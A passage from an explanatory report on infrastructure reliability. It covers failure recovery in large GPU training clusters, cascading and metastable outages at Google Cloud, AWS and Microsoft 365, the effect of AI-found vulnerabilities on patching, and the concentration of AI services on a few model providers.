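The formula leaves out restart time, which hardly matters when failures are days apart. But Kokolis and colleagues' own estimate of training efficiency is valid only if the restart time plus half the checkpoint interval is much shorter than the time between failures. In the example, a ten-minute restart brings that sum to about 14 minutes, nearly half the time between failures.

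Lee and colleagues use a newer formula that includes the restart time, R:

T = S + √(S² + 2S(M + R))

For the same cluster with a ten-minute restart, it gives a checkpoint interval of 10 minutes, and the job does useful work only 60% of the time. Instant restarts would raise that to 77%, a gain that better checkpoint timing can't match.

Restarts also get slower as clusters grow, because more GPUs have to reconnect. Lee and colleagues project that a 600,000-GPU cluster would fail every five minutes and that each restart could take more than an hour, so an ordinary synchronous job would make almost no progress. They call this the *restart-dominant regime*.

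Much of the time a restart takes is avoidable waiting. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the delays, starting with the communication software, which by default waits ten minutes before giving up on a GPU that has stopped responding. The paper's system copies each GPU's essential state into a neighbouring server's memory at every step, using network capacity that training leaves idle. On 128 GPUs, it cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29.

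Some failures can be fixed without new hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures. The system described in the paper keeps a standby program ready on each server and stores the model's state where it survives a crash of the main program. Kim, Kim and Kim tested it on up to 72 GPUs and used a simulation to estimate more than 95% productive time on 131,072 GPUs.

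### Keeping the healthy groups running

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 40% fewer than the Llama 3 job. But it used twice as many GPUs, so it stopped slightly more often, about every 2.6 hours. It spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, compared with just over 90% for Llama 3.

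| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 job (2024) | 32,000-GPU job (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Devices on a server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Software bugs | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Silent data corruption (2026 figure includes other numerical errors) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
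| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The Llama 3 column uses the paper's counts because the paper's printed share for faulty GPUs, 30.1%, doesn't match its count of 148 out of 419.

Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions in each job to hardware, but the mix of hardware faults changed. Its engineers had fixed particular GPU faults and removed faulty GPUs more aggressively, and other weaknesses then made up more of the total. One was a bug in the storage drives' built-in software that left drives unable to save data. Such a bug can affect every drive of the same model, so the hardware total includes at least one common-cause failure that began in software.

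Salpekar and colleagues found that ordinary recovery worked well at 32,000 GPUs but took up to ten minutes at around 100,000. They expected a failure every 18 minutes at that size, which would leave eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. They don't explain how they got 18 minutes. The failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job implies a failure about every 50 minutes at the larger size, which would leave 80% of the time for training. Both percentages leave out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work.

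A new method lets the healthy groups of GPUs keep training when one group fails. In the full-scale test, 12 groups, each with 8,192 GPUs, trained copies of the model, and the engineers deliberately shut one group down. After 60 seconds without a response, the other groups stopped including it when they averaged their results, repeated the interrupted step and continued with eleven twelfths of the cluster's usual output.

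The missing group then has to catch up with copies of the model that change every 20 seconds. For example, while the healthy groups work on step 100, it copies one group's model as it stood after step 99. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero but receives the combined gradient from the others and makes the same change to its parameters. All 12 copies then match again and can start step 101 together.

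Salpekar and colleagues measured stalls that add up to nearly five minutes, about three minutes when the group failed and 100 seconds when it rejoined. With a failure every 18 minutes, stalls of that length would raise useful training time from 44% to about 72%. The paper puts the total stall at about three minutes, which would raise useful time to 80%, but this appears to assume two fixes that had yet to be tested at full scale, one of them to a system that smooths sudden changes in the cluster's power use. If failures came every 50 minutes, a three-minute stall would allow about 93%, compared with 80% under ordinary recovery.

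Training with a changing number of groups might also produce a worse model. The engineers tested this on 256 GPUs and found larger fluctuations during training but no lasting loss of quality, even when they removed three groups at once. They acknowledge that the result may not hold on a full-sized cluster.

### A smaller cluster with a rougher record

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers, including three spares. Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 server-days. That is in the same range as the rates for Meta's clusters, although Lablup's count includes some cases of poor performance.

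Recovery was less reliable than at Meta. Lablup studied 12 cases in which software repeatedly restarted a failed job, usually about every 11 minutes, and only four ended with the job running again. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time, with a median downtime of 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for automatic restarts. The samples are small, and the cases that people handled may have been harder.

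Restarting a job can't help if it goes back to a broken machine. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times Lablup's operators excluded a server from a job. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues recorded a 1,024-GPU job that failed and restarted 35 times. The job had high priority, so its restarts pushed other jobs off their machines 548 times. Meta's clusters therefore run frequent health checks and remove a suspect server before work returns to it.

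Lablup's engineers also ran into a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. They needed data from several of the five organisations involved to diagnose it. The problem fits Perrow's concept of interactive complexity.

### Slow parts and wrong answers

A slow part may raise no alarm, unlike a dead one, which stops the job. If one GPU needs 30 seconds for a step that takes the others 20, every step takes 30 seconds, and the cluster loses a third of its output. Meta's new method wouldn't remove that GPU, because the method's 60-second timeout would never expire.

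A single slow network link can have the same effect. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 GPUs and cut the capacity of one GPU's link by 50% to 88%. The whole data exchange slowed to that link's pace. Rerouting the data made the exchange up to 7.1 times faster. They cite an earlier finding that congestion slowdowns last 72 minutes on average, long enough to affect more than 200 steps of 20 seconds each.

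These slowdowns come and go, so *ARGUS* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring instead of short checks after someone notices a problem. Meta's monitoring software looks for the slow GPU by checking which one waits the least, because the last GPU to join an exchange never has to wait for the others. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that combines continuous monitoring with separate tests of suspect servers, and reports that the system cut the variation in performance between runs from 20% to 1%.

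Estimates of the waste vary, partly because not every slowdown comes from a fault. Lablup cites one study in which slow parts affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by about 35% on average. Another study found that slowdowns wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours, mainly because work was divided unevenly and the software paused.

*Silent data corruption* is worse, because the hardware computes a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) examines permanent chip defects, which factory tests can miss or which can develop with age. Some appear only at certain voltages or temperatures. Synchronous training can spread the error to every copy of the model through the averaged gradient. The next checkpoint then saves the error, so restoring that checkpoint brings it back.

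Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 job to silent corruption, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In the 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the faulty server by working out which one held those parameters. They now also run identical training on individual servers and compare the results, which should match exactly.

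These counts include only detected errors. The higher share in 2026 may partly reflect better detection, since Kokolis and colleagues found that recorded failure rates tended to rise when engineers added a new health check.

Experiments suggest that much corruption does little harm but that some is very damaging. Tyagi and colleagues ran 7,664 training runs with simulated chip defects. Training usually withstood infrequent errors, but errors in certain circuits and number formats could make it fail completely even at moderate rates. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found lasting effects from errors in the calculations a model uses to decide which parts of a text are relevant to one another. Their method protected training and added 1.65–6.76% to its running time.

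In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tried a simpler remedy. Their software checks for suspicious changes to the parameters and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This effectively limited the damage. Both remedies were tested on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well they would work on one with 2 trillion.

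### Why the stoppages stay small

Only three of the Llama 3 job's interruptions required significant manual work, even though a training cluster is complex and tightly coupled. Meta's accounts describe nothing like the serious accidents that Perrow expected in such systems, but companies may be less willing to publish details of a run they had to abandon.

Training clusters usually recover, probably mainly because a training job can stop safely. When a GPU fails, thousands of others stand idle, but the failure usually doesn't damage them. Engineers can replace the broken part and return the model to its state a few minutes earlier, which nobody could do with the reactor at Three Mile Island. A ten-minute delay is expensive, but it doesn't interrupt a service the public is using, as a failure in a model already serving customers might.

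A cluster can therefore limit the damage from constant internal faults if its saved state is sound and working replacement parts are available. Silent corruption can damage the saved state, and replacements can run out if too many parts fail together. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use, enough to cover an occasional breakdown, but a burst pipe over a single row of racks could disable more than three.

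## How faults in cloud software spread

A training job can stop for ten minutes and resume from its latest checkpoint, but a cloud service keeps receiving requests while it is down, and the people and programs waiting for an answer usually try again. Large outages at Google Cloud in June 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 and Microsoft 365 in November 2026 all began with small software faults, and in each case a rush of restarting or waiting machines slowed the recovery.

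Customers reach AI services through the same kinds of software. A working model can be unreachable because the program that checks customers' permissions has crashed or a database's address has disappeared.

### A blank field at Google Cloud

Google Cloud checks outside requests to its services with a program called Service Control, which confirms that the customer has permission and hasn't exceeded a usage quota. Each region runs its own copies. According to Google's incident report, engineers added a new kind of quota check on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region, so that a fault would show up in one place before reaching the others. No fault appeared during the release because the new code ran only when it met a particular type of policy entry, and no such entry existed yet.

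On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the databases that Service Control reads. Google manages quotas globally, so the databases copied the entry to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field and crashed. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same entry and crashed again.

This was a common-cause failure. The regions failed because they all read the same entry, not because one brought down another, so separating them didn't help. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the failure.

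Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within about 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in Google's large Iowa region, where so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control lacked a standard precaution, a random delay that spreads restarts out. Engineers had to limit the number of restarts and send some of the load to other databases.

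The outage blocked requests to dozens of products, including Vertex AI, which companies use to access Google's AI models. It did not stop virtual machines that were already running.

### An empty address at Amazon

The AWS outage began with the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical address of a machine. The affected name belonged to DynamoDB, a database that customers use and that many other AWS services use to track their own work. DynamoDB's machines change constantly, so AWS had automated the updates to its address record. One program, the Planner, wrote plans listing the addresses to use, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy ran in a different availability zone so that the loss of one zone wouldn't stop the updates.

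Amazon's account of the outage describes a *race condition*, an error that depends on the order in which independent programs happen to finish. On the night of 19–20 October 2025, in the Northern Virginia region, the programs acted in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
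3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address record and replaced the latest plan with its old one. Its check was long out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor, clearing away plans that were many versions old, deleted the plan that had just come into use. The record now contained no addresses at all.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to restore the record by hand. The case supports Sagan's point about redundancy, because the race could only happen with more than one Enactor.

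DynamoDB was unreachable for a little over two and a half hours, and the effects on other services lasted another eleven hours. AWS needs a current *lease* on each physical server to start virtual machines there. The lease is a temporary record that the server is available and under AWS's control. The program that renews leases relies on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program began renewing leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that leases expired again before it finished, which created more work. Amazon calls this *congestive collapse*. Its engineers had no established procedure for handling the collapse. They ended it about three hours after the database came back by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program.

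New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, tested the new ones before their networks were ready, marked them as faulty and took them out of service, then put them back when a later test succeeded. Engineers turned off some of this automatic switching to stop it from removing useful capacity. Unlike Google's outage, this was a cascade, with each delayed service disrupting the next. But it was largely confined to one region, and machines that were already running mostly stayed up.

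### Four ordinary conditions at Microsoft

Microsoft 365 is Microsoft's package of office services. Users reach its email service, Exchange Online, through a *gateway*, a large group of servers that accept incoming connections and pass them on. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the outage of 12–13 November to a latent defect in these servers.

Microsoft introduced the defect in July with a fix it had written for the gateway. The fix caused *lock contention*, which occurs when many tasks queue for the same resource, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Under heavy load, the queue used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding. Servers with more processor cores were more vulnerable because more tasks could compete at once. Microsoft's load tests had mainly used weaker machines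 with fewer cores, and a different pattern of traffic. Microsoft had released the fix gradually over several weeks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Three further conditions exposed the defect:

- Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service.
- At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange used. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* attributes the move to a routing problem in the eastern United States.
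- About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

In its preliminary account, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft blamed the missing 14% on an unrelated problem from the day before. Its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The difference matters because operators can postpone maintenance, unlike a breakdown, when extra traffic arrives.

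According to the final report, these three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect. This is close to the kind of accident Perrow described, in which ordinary events combine in a way nobody foresaw. Everything that contributed to the outage arose inside Microsoft, except customer demand, which peaks every working day, and perhaps the routing problem.

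As servers stopped responding, traffic software sent their connections to the remaining ones. The extra load made those servers more likely to hit the same defect. When North America ran out of working capacity, the software sent that region's traffic to other regions and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% of North American gateway servers were unresponsive. Early accounts wrongly applied this figure to the whole gateway.

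Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic data from many broadband providers to trace the Microsoft outage across 32 locations that lost service. Within 14 minutes of the collapse, traffic at half of them had fallen below 50% of normal, and London, Brazil and India were down within about 20 minutes. Infoblox dates the collapse to 17:35 UTC, while Microsoft puts the start of the outage at 16:20. Both could be right if the gateway was failing for some users before most of it collapsed.

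Moving traffic away from failing equipment had worked seven months before the November failure. On 2 April 2026, part of a Microsoft data centre in the central United States began to malfunction, and users as far away as Tokyo and Frankfurt lost access because their requests depended on it. Hicks and Collins (2026) report in *Why Localized Failures Go Global* that restarting the affected equipment did not fix the problem, but moving its traffic to healthy equipment restored most service in a little over an hour. They also warned that the equipment receiving the traffic then carries extra load. That equipment had enough spare capacity in April, but in November the receiving servers had the same defect, so moving the traffic spread the failure.

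Microsoft keeps two gateway systems that differ in design, so that many services can move from one to the other. Teams and the file-storage services moved off the failing gateway and recovered earlier. Exchange Online couldn't move "for scale reasons", according to the preliminary report quoted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), so that gateway was a single point of failure for email. As a result, Microsoft's Copilot assistant had trouble with features that relied on Exchange, and tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models search a customer's Microsoft mail and calendar returned errors.

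### How lost capacity becomes an overload

A system can lose most of its spare capacity before anything appears to be wrong. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. At 7,000 requests a second, it runs at 70% of capacity. Engineers take 14 servers out for maintenance, and the other 86 run at 81% (7,000/8,600). Another service then moves to the gateway and raises traffic by 15%, which brings the 86 servers to 94% (8,050/8,600). Users may notice slower replies, but every request still gets an answer.

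Now six more servers fail. The remaining 80 can handle 8,000 requests a second but receive 8,050. If overloaded servers eventually stop responding, each failure raises the load on the others, and nothing in the system halts the process. In the branching model, λ has risen above 1.

With all 100 servers working and its usual traffic, the gateway could have lost 30 before running out of capacity. After the maintenance left it with 86 servers and traffic rose, it could lose only five. An operator who checked each change separately might have approved both, since 86 servers can easily carry the usual traffic and 100 can easily carry the increased traffic.

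A defect like Microsoft's lowers the limit further. If the servers in the example stopped working at 90% load, the cascade would start as soon as the extra traffic arrived, even without the six failures.

### Why restarted servers fail again

An overload can also continue after its cause is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. In their account, a trigger pushes the system into overload, and a *sustaining effect*, usually a feedback loop, keeps it there. The most common loop involves retries. A program that gets no answer sends its request again, which adds to the load that prevented the answer. When many programs do this at once, engineers call it a *retry storm*.

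Suppose that programs using the 100-server gateway try each request three times before giving up. On a normal day, almost every first attempt succeeds, so the gateway receives 7,000 attempts a second. During an outage, every attempt fails, and the same demand produces 21,000 attempts a second. Even if engineers bring back all 100 servers at once, the servers can handle only 10,000 a second. Requests then wait so long that the servers spend their time answering programs that have already given up. In the worst case, no useful answer gets through, so the programs keep sending 21,000 attempts a second. The gateway stays overloaded even though demand is no higher than it was the day before, when the gateway ran at 70% of capacity.

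Bringing servers back a few at a time makes things worse if traffic can reach them immediately. With ten servers sharing 21,000 attempts a second, each would receive 2,100, or 21 times what it can handle.

Without any other defence, the gateway can escape only if demand falls below about 3,333 new requests a second, because three times that number is just within its capacity. Below this level, the system recovers by itself once the trigger has gone. Between 3,333 and 10,000, it works normally, but a large enough disturbance can trap it. Bronson and colleagues call this the *vulnerable* state and note that companies choose to run in it because it is more efficient. To avoid it through spare capacity alone, the company in this example would have to leave two thirds of its servers idle.

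*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. The paper also classified at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade as metastable. Its evidence comes largely from public incident reports, so the sample favours failures that were long or embarrassing enough for a company to explain, and it can't show how common metastable failures are among all outages.

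Infoblox's measurements suggest a retry storm during the Microsoft outage, with email programs and phones repeatedly trying to connect to Exchange. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above the expected level while responses fell to about 73% below it, so at the peak there were roughly six times as many attempts per response as usual (1.68/0.27). Microsoft reported that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online.

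From inside a data centre, retries look much like a surge in demand, so they can also mislead the people handling the outage. Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the start, to establish that it had too few working servers, not a traffic spike, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and an internal memo compared the response to a "fog of war".

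Engineers usually undo a bad release by returning to the previous version, but Microsoft's tools for this couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old. Microsoft's engineers instead wrote a new update and began installing it at 7:20 UTC on 13 November. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update and restart it again before returning it to use. They worked through large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half a region, and restored traffic gradually. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) says the impact ended at 16:10 UTC, almost 24 hours after it started.

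Infoblox classifies the outage as a metastable failure, and it does have the characteristic loop. But the defect remained in each server until engineers installed the update, so it is hard to tell how many relapses it caused and how many came from the waiting traffic alone. The lease problem at AWS is a clearer example of a metastable failure. About three hours after DynamoDB started working again, the renewal program was still creating work faster than it could complete it.

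Bronson and colleagues argue that the root cause of a metastable failure is the sustaining loop, not the trigger, because many different triggers can start the same loop. This fits the AWS case well, since any fault that made the leases expire together, whether a race condition or a lightning strike, could have had the same result. Removing the loop protects an operator against both.

### The same update everywhere

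The security software company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide failure in July 2024, without any overload, when it sent Windows computers a file describing new threats to look for. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found the file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, a memory error crashed Windows.

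Microsoft estimated that the faulty file affected 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages but sent this type of file to all its customers at once. Google made almost the same mistake a year later, when it staged the release of its code but not of the policy entry.

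### Defences and where they failed

*Staged rollout* means releasing a change to a few machines first and watching for problems before continuing. It works only if the conditions that expose a defect occur during the wait. Microsoft's code ran under ordinary load for months before the particular combination of conditions on 12 November, and a longer wait might have caught its defect. Google's new code received no blank fields until the release was over, and a longer wait wouldn't have helped because nothing would have activated the code. A *feature flag*, a switch that turns new code on for a few users or regions at a time, would have been more useful there. According to Google's report, it would have revealed the fault in advance.

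Checks on a change can fail too. In the week after the AWS outage, a faulty configuration disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites and applications, for more than eight hours. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that a software defect let the configuration past the safety checks. As some machines failed to load it and dropped out, their traffic shifted unevenly to the healthy ones. Engineers stopped all further changes and gradually reinstalled the last version known to work. Earlier that month, Microsoft had caused another outage in the same service by bypassing its protection system during a clean-up. It had since tightened its procedures to prevent another bypass, but these didn't stop the later configuration, which got through because of the defect.

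*Isolated cells* divide a service into groups of machines that each serve some of the customers and can't pass their load to one another. They limit how many customers a cascade can reach, but each cell has less spare capacity to absorb a fault. If the 100-server gateway were split into ten cells of ten servers, each running at 70%, four failures in one cell would overload it (7/6, or 117%). The same four failures in a single pool of 100 would raise the load on the remaining servers only to about 73%. But even if the overloaded cell collapsed completely, 90% of customers would keep their service. Cells therefore make sense for an operator who would accept more small outages to avoid a very large one.

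AWS's separation of regions largely worked in October 2025. Google's regions ran on separate machines but shared data, so they failed together. Microsoft had divided its gateway into thousands of units, but traffic could still move between regions when one ran out of capacity. Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and a partitioned gateway, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

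*Load shedding* means refusing some requests immediately so that the rest get an answer. It can break a retry loop because programs don't retry requests that have been answered. Suppose the repaired 100-server gateway accepts 10,000 attempts a second and refuses the others using almost no computing power. Only 7,000 new requests arrive each second, so the backlog shrinks by 3,000 a second, and a backlog of 900,000 would clear in five minutes. A related defence makes programs wait longer after each failed attempt and randomly varies the wait so that they don't all retry at the same time. Google's Service Control lacked this second defence. Engineers at Google and AWS ended up limiting work by hand, and Microsoft made load shedding one of its five areas of work after the outage.

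AI companies would have particular trouble deciding what to refuse. An email server can reject a connection, and the sending program will usually deliver the message later. But a model provider may be partway through a long task for one customer when another's request arrives, and abandoning that task wastes the computing already done.

A service can also try to *operate without the control plane* by keeping what it needs for its current work on machines that are already running. This protected many customers in the Google and AWS outages, as long as they didn't need to start new machines. Google has since decided that Service Control should "fail open", letting requests through when the checking program breaks down. This will let some customers exceed their quotas, which is probably a much smaller problem than refusing everyone. Failing open would be harder to justify for a check on who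 may read a bank's records.

This defence did little to help Exchange users, because their connections passed through the gateway itself. No other gateway was large enough to take Exchange's traffic, so users had no other way to reach their mailboxes, even though these were intact.

*Fault-injection tests* deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. They are hard to design for failures that need several conditions at once. If engineers list 20 conditions that might matter, there are 190 possible pairs but 4,845 groups of four. Microsoft's outage involved four conditions. Testing the recovery is more practical, because many different failures end in the same state. A company could shut down a whole test system, let requests accumulate and check whether it can start again. Microsoft acknowledged that its automated recovery wasn't designed for so many unresponsive servers.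 After its own outage, Amazon promised new tests of lease recovery.

Past failures can provide some of the same information if companies investigate them. According to IBTimes UK, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for these services, wrote in an internal memo that the failed component had had about ten years' worth of "acceptable failures". The high reliability organisations in the Berkeley studies would have treated at least some of those as warnings. This criticism is easier to make in hindsight, though, because a component that handles billions of connections will have many failures that never lead to anything worse.

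### Whether AI-found flaws are making outages more likely

In November 2026, several commentators and officials blamed a series of technology outages on rushed *patches*, updates that fix security flaws. They argued that AI models had become very good at finding flaws in software, so companies had to install more patches with less time to test them.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft alone addressed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). In a recorded meeting in May, a Microsoft manager said that engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model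 Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone.

More patches could cause more outages even if each one were as safe as before. If one patch in 10,000 caused a serious outage, a company that installs 60 patches a month would have an outage about every 14 years, and one that installs 1,200 a month would have one about every eight months. The increase in risk is probably smaller than the number of flaws suggests, since one update can repair many of them. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at the security firm A Security, told reporters that each patch has also become riskier, because emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. He gave no failure rates, which would be the most direct evidence for his claim.

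Microsoft's outage is a poor example of hurried patching. The July fix went out over several weeks and ran for months before it caused trouble. Microsoft described it as a fix written for the gateway, but that description doesn't establish whether it closed a security flaw or whether an AI tool found the problem. The company ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes of the outage. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that there was so far no indication that the recent outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports separate technical explanations for Microsoft's failure and for the telecommunications fault that halted US flights the next day.

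Many companies seem to patch slowly. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, and says that many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical ones. It also argues that discovering old flaws makes software safer in the long run. Both points are compatible with the patching claim, because a bank that is slow on average may still rush a patch for a flaw that has just made the news, and fixing a flaw can cause an outage even when the flaw is worth fixing.

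Companies don't need to treat every flaw as an emergency. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. If companies could identify early which flaws attackers would exploit, they could rush out those patches and test the rest properly. But attackers may just not have reached the other flaws yet, and the AI tools that help defenders find flaws can also help attackers write exploits for them.

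The risk may grow as companies shorten their deadlines for deploying fixes. Jason Henderson, the president of Microsoft's core 365 business, has set a goal of getting urgent security fixes from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. In a separate incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. A one-hour limit would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw, and the same speed would have helped Microsoft repair its gateway sooner. But it would leave only minutes to observe each stage of a rollout, so a defect that appears only at the daily traffic peak could reach every region before the first peak arrived.

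## What happens when many services depend on a few AI models

AI model providers run the cloud software that other online businesses use, plus a newer layer of software that serves the models. A fault in either can affect thousands of customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, says that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The figure is rough, because the report also says that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents relying on these providers.

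### How a fault reaches the customers

A customer's program sends each question to the provider's *application programming interface* (API), a web address that accepts text and returns the model's reply. An identity service checks the customer's key, and routing software then picks a group of machines in a cloud region. On those machines, a program called the *inference engine* holds the model in the accelerators' memory and computes the reply.

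Customers share the first of these steps, so a fault in the API or the identity service can cut them all off, as in Google's outage of June 2025. A fault in one group of machines should affect only the requests sent there, provided the routing software detects the fault and stops sending more, which doesn't always happen. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), who work at Microsoft, found in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* that 74% of the serious incidents they studied appeared to customers as a general server error. They take this as a sign that requests kept going to engines that couldn't answer them.

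### What breaks inside a model service

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses, and two studies draw on its internal incident records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Two researchers separately read the engineers' notes on the most severe incidents and labelled the causes.

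Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out GPUs and network or storage faults, caused 27.2% of serious incidents, more than any other category. Configuration errors caused 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' misuse of the service 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. Configuration errors, code bugs and operators' mistakes together caused about twice as many serious incidents as infrastructure problems.

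AI incidents also took about 72% longer to fix than the others, on average. Microsoft keeps the actual times secret, so Chen and colleagues give them in arbitrary units, 1.12 against 0.65. One reason for the gap is that people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Another is that the cause is hard to infer from the symptoms. If a model produces gibberish, the cause may be a damaged GPU, a wrong setting or a bug. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

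Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 incidents from April to June 2025. They attributed 94 (60%) to the inference engine, 31 (20%) to infrastructure, 25 (16%) to how a model was set up and 6 (4%) to operations. The most common engine failure was a timeout. A long answer can take so much time that the customer-facing software returns an error, even though the machine behind it goes on to finish the answer. Microsoft's remedies included sending the answer in pieces as the model generates it, which keeps the connection open. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% within a month.

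The two studies use different categories, so these percentages don't show that Microsoft's hardware became more reliable between them. An overloaded model server could count as an engine failure in the later study and as a configuration or infrastructure problem in the earlier one. Monitoring software detected 74% of the 2025 incidents before customers reported them, up from 62% in the earlier study. The increase may reflect better monitoring or just a different selection of incidents.

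In 150 of the 156 incidents, the fault affected a single *endpoint*, the address of one deployed model. All 156 were graded 2 or 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. This suggests that Microsoft usually contains failures of that severity well, but the sample includes no incidents graded 0 or 1, where one would most expect failures that spread.

A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to fix, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours. Of the 156 incidents, nearly half needed only monitoring, 44 needed an urgent change to code or settings, and only seven were resolved mainly by moving traffic elsewhere.

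### How often the services are down

OpenAI reported on its status page that its APIs were available 99.99% of the time and ChatGPT 99.91% from December 2025 to March 2026. Over 90 days, that would mean about 13 minutes of downtime for the APIs and two hours for ChatGPT. But OpenAI averages these figures over all subscription levels, models and types of error, so a customer who relied on one model may have had much more downtime. If ChatGPT's 12 listed components counted equally, one of them could fail for a whole day and add only two hours to the average downtime.

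Later figures are worse. Based on the companies' status pages on 4 September, Notebookcheck (2026) reported that ChatGPT had been down for 8 hours in the previous 90 days and Anthropic's Claude for 13 hours. They were therefore available about 99.6% and 99.4% of the time.

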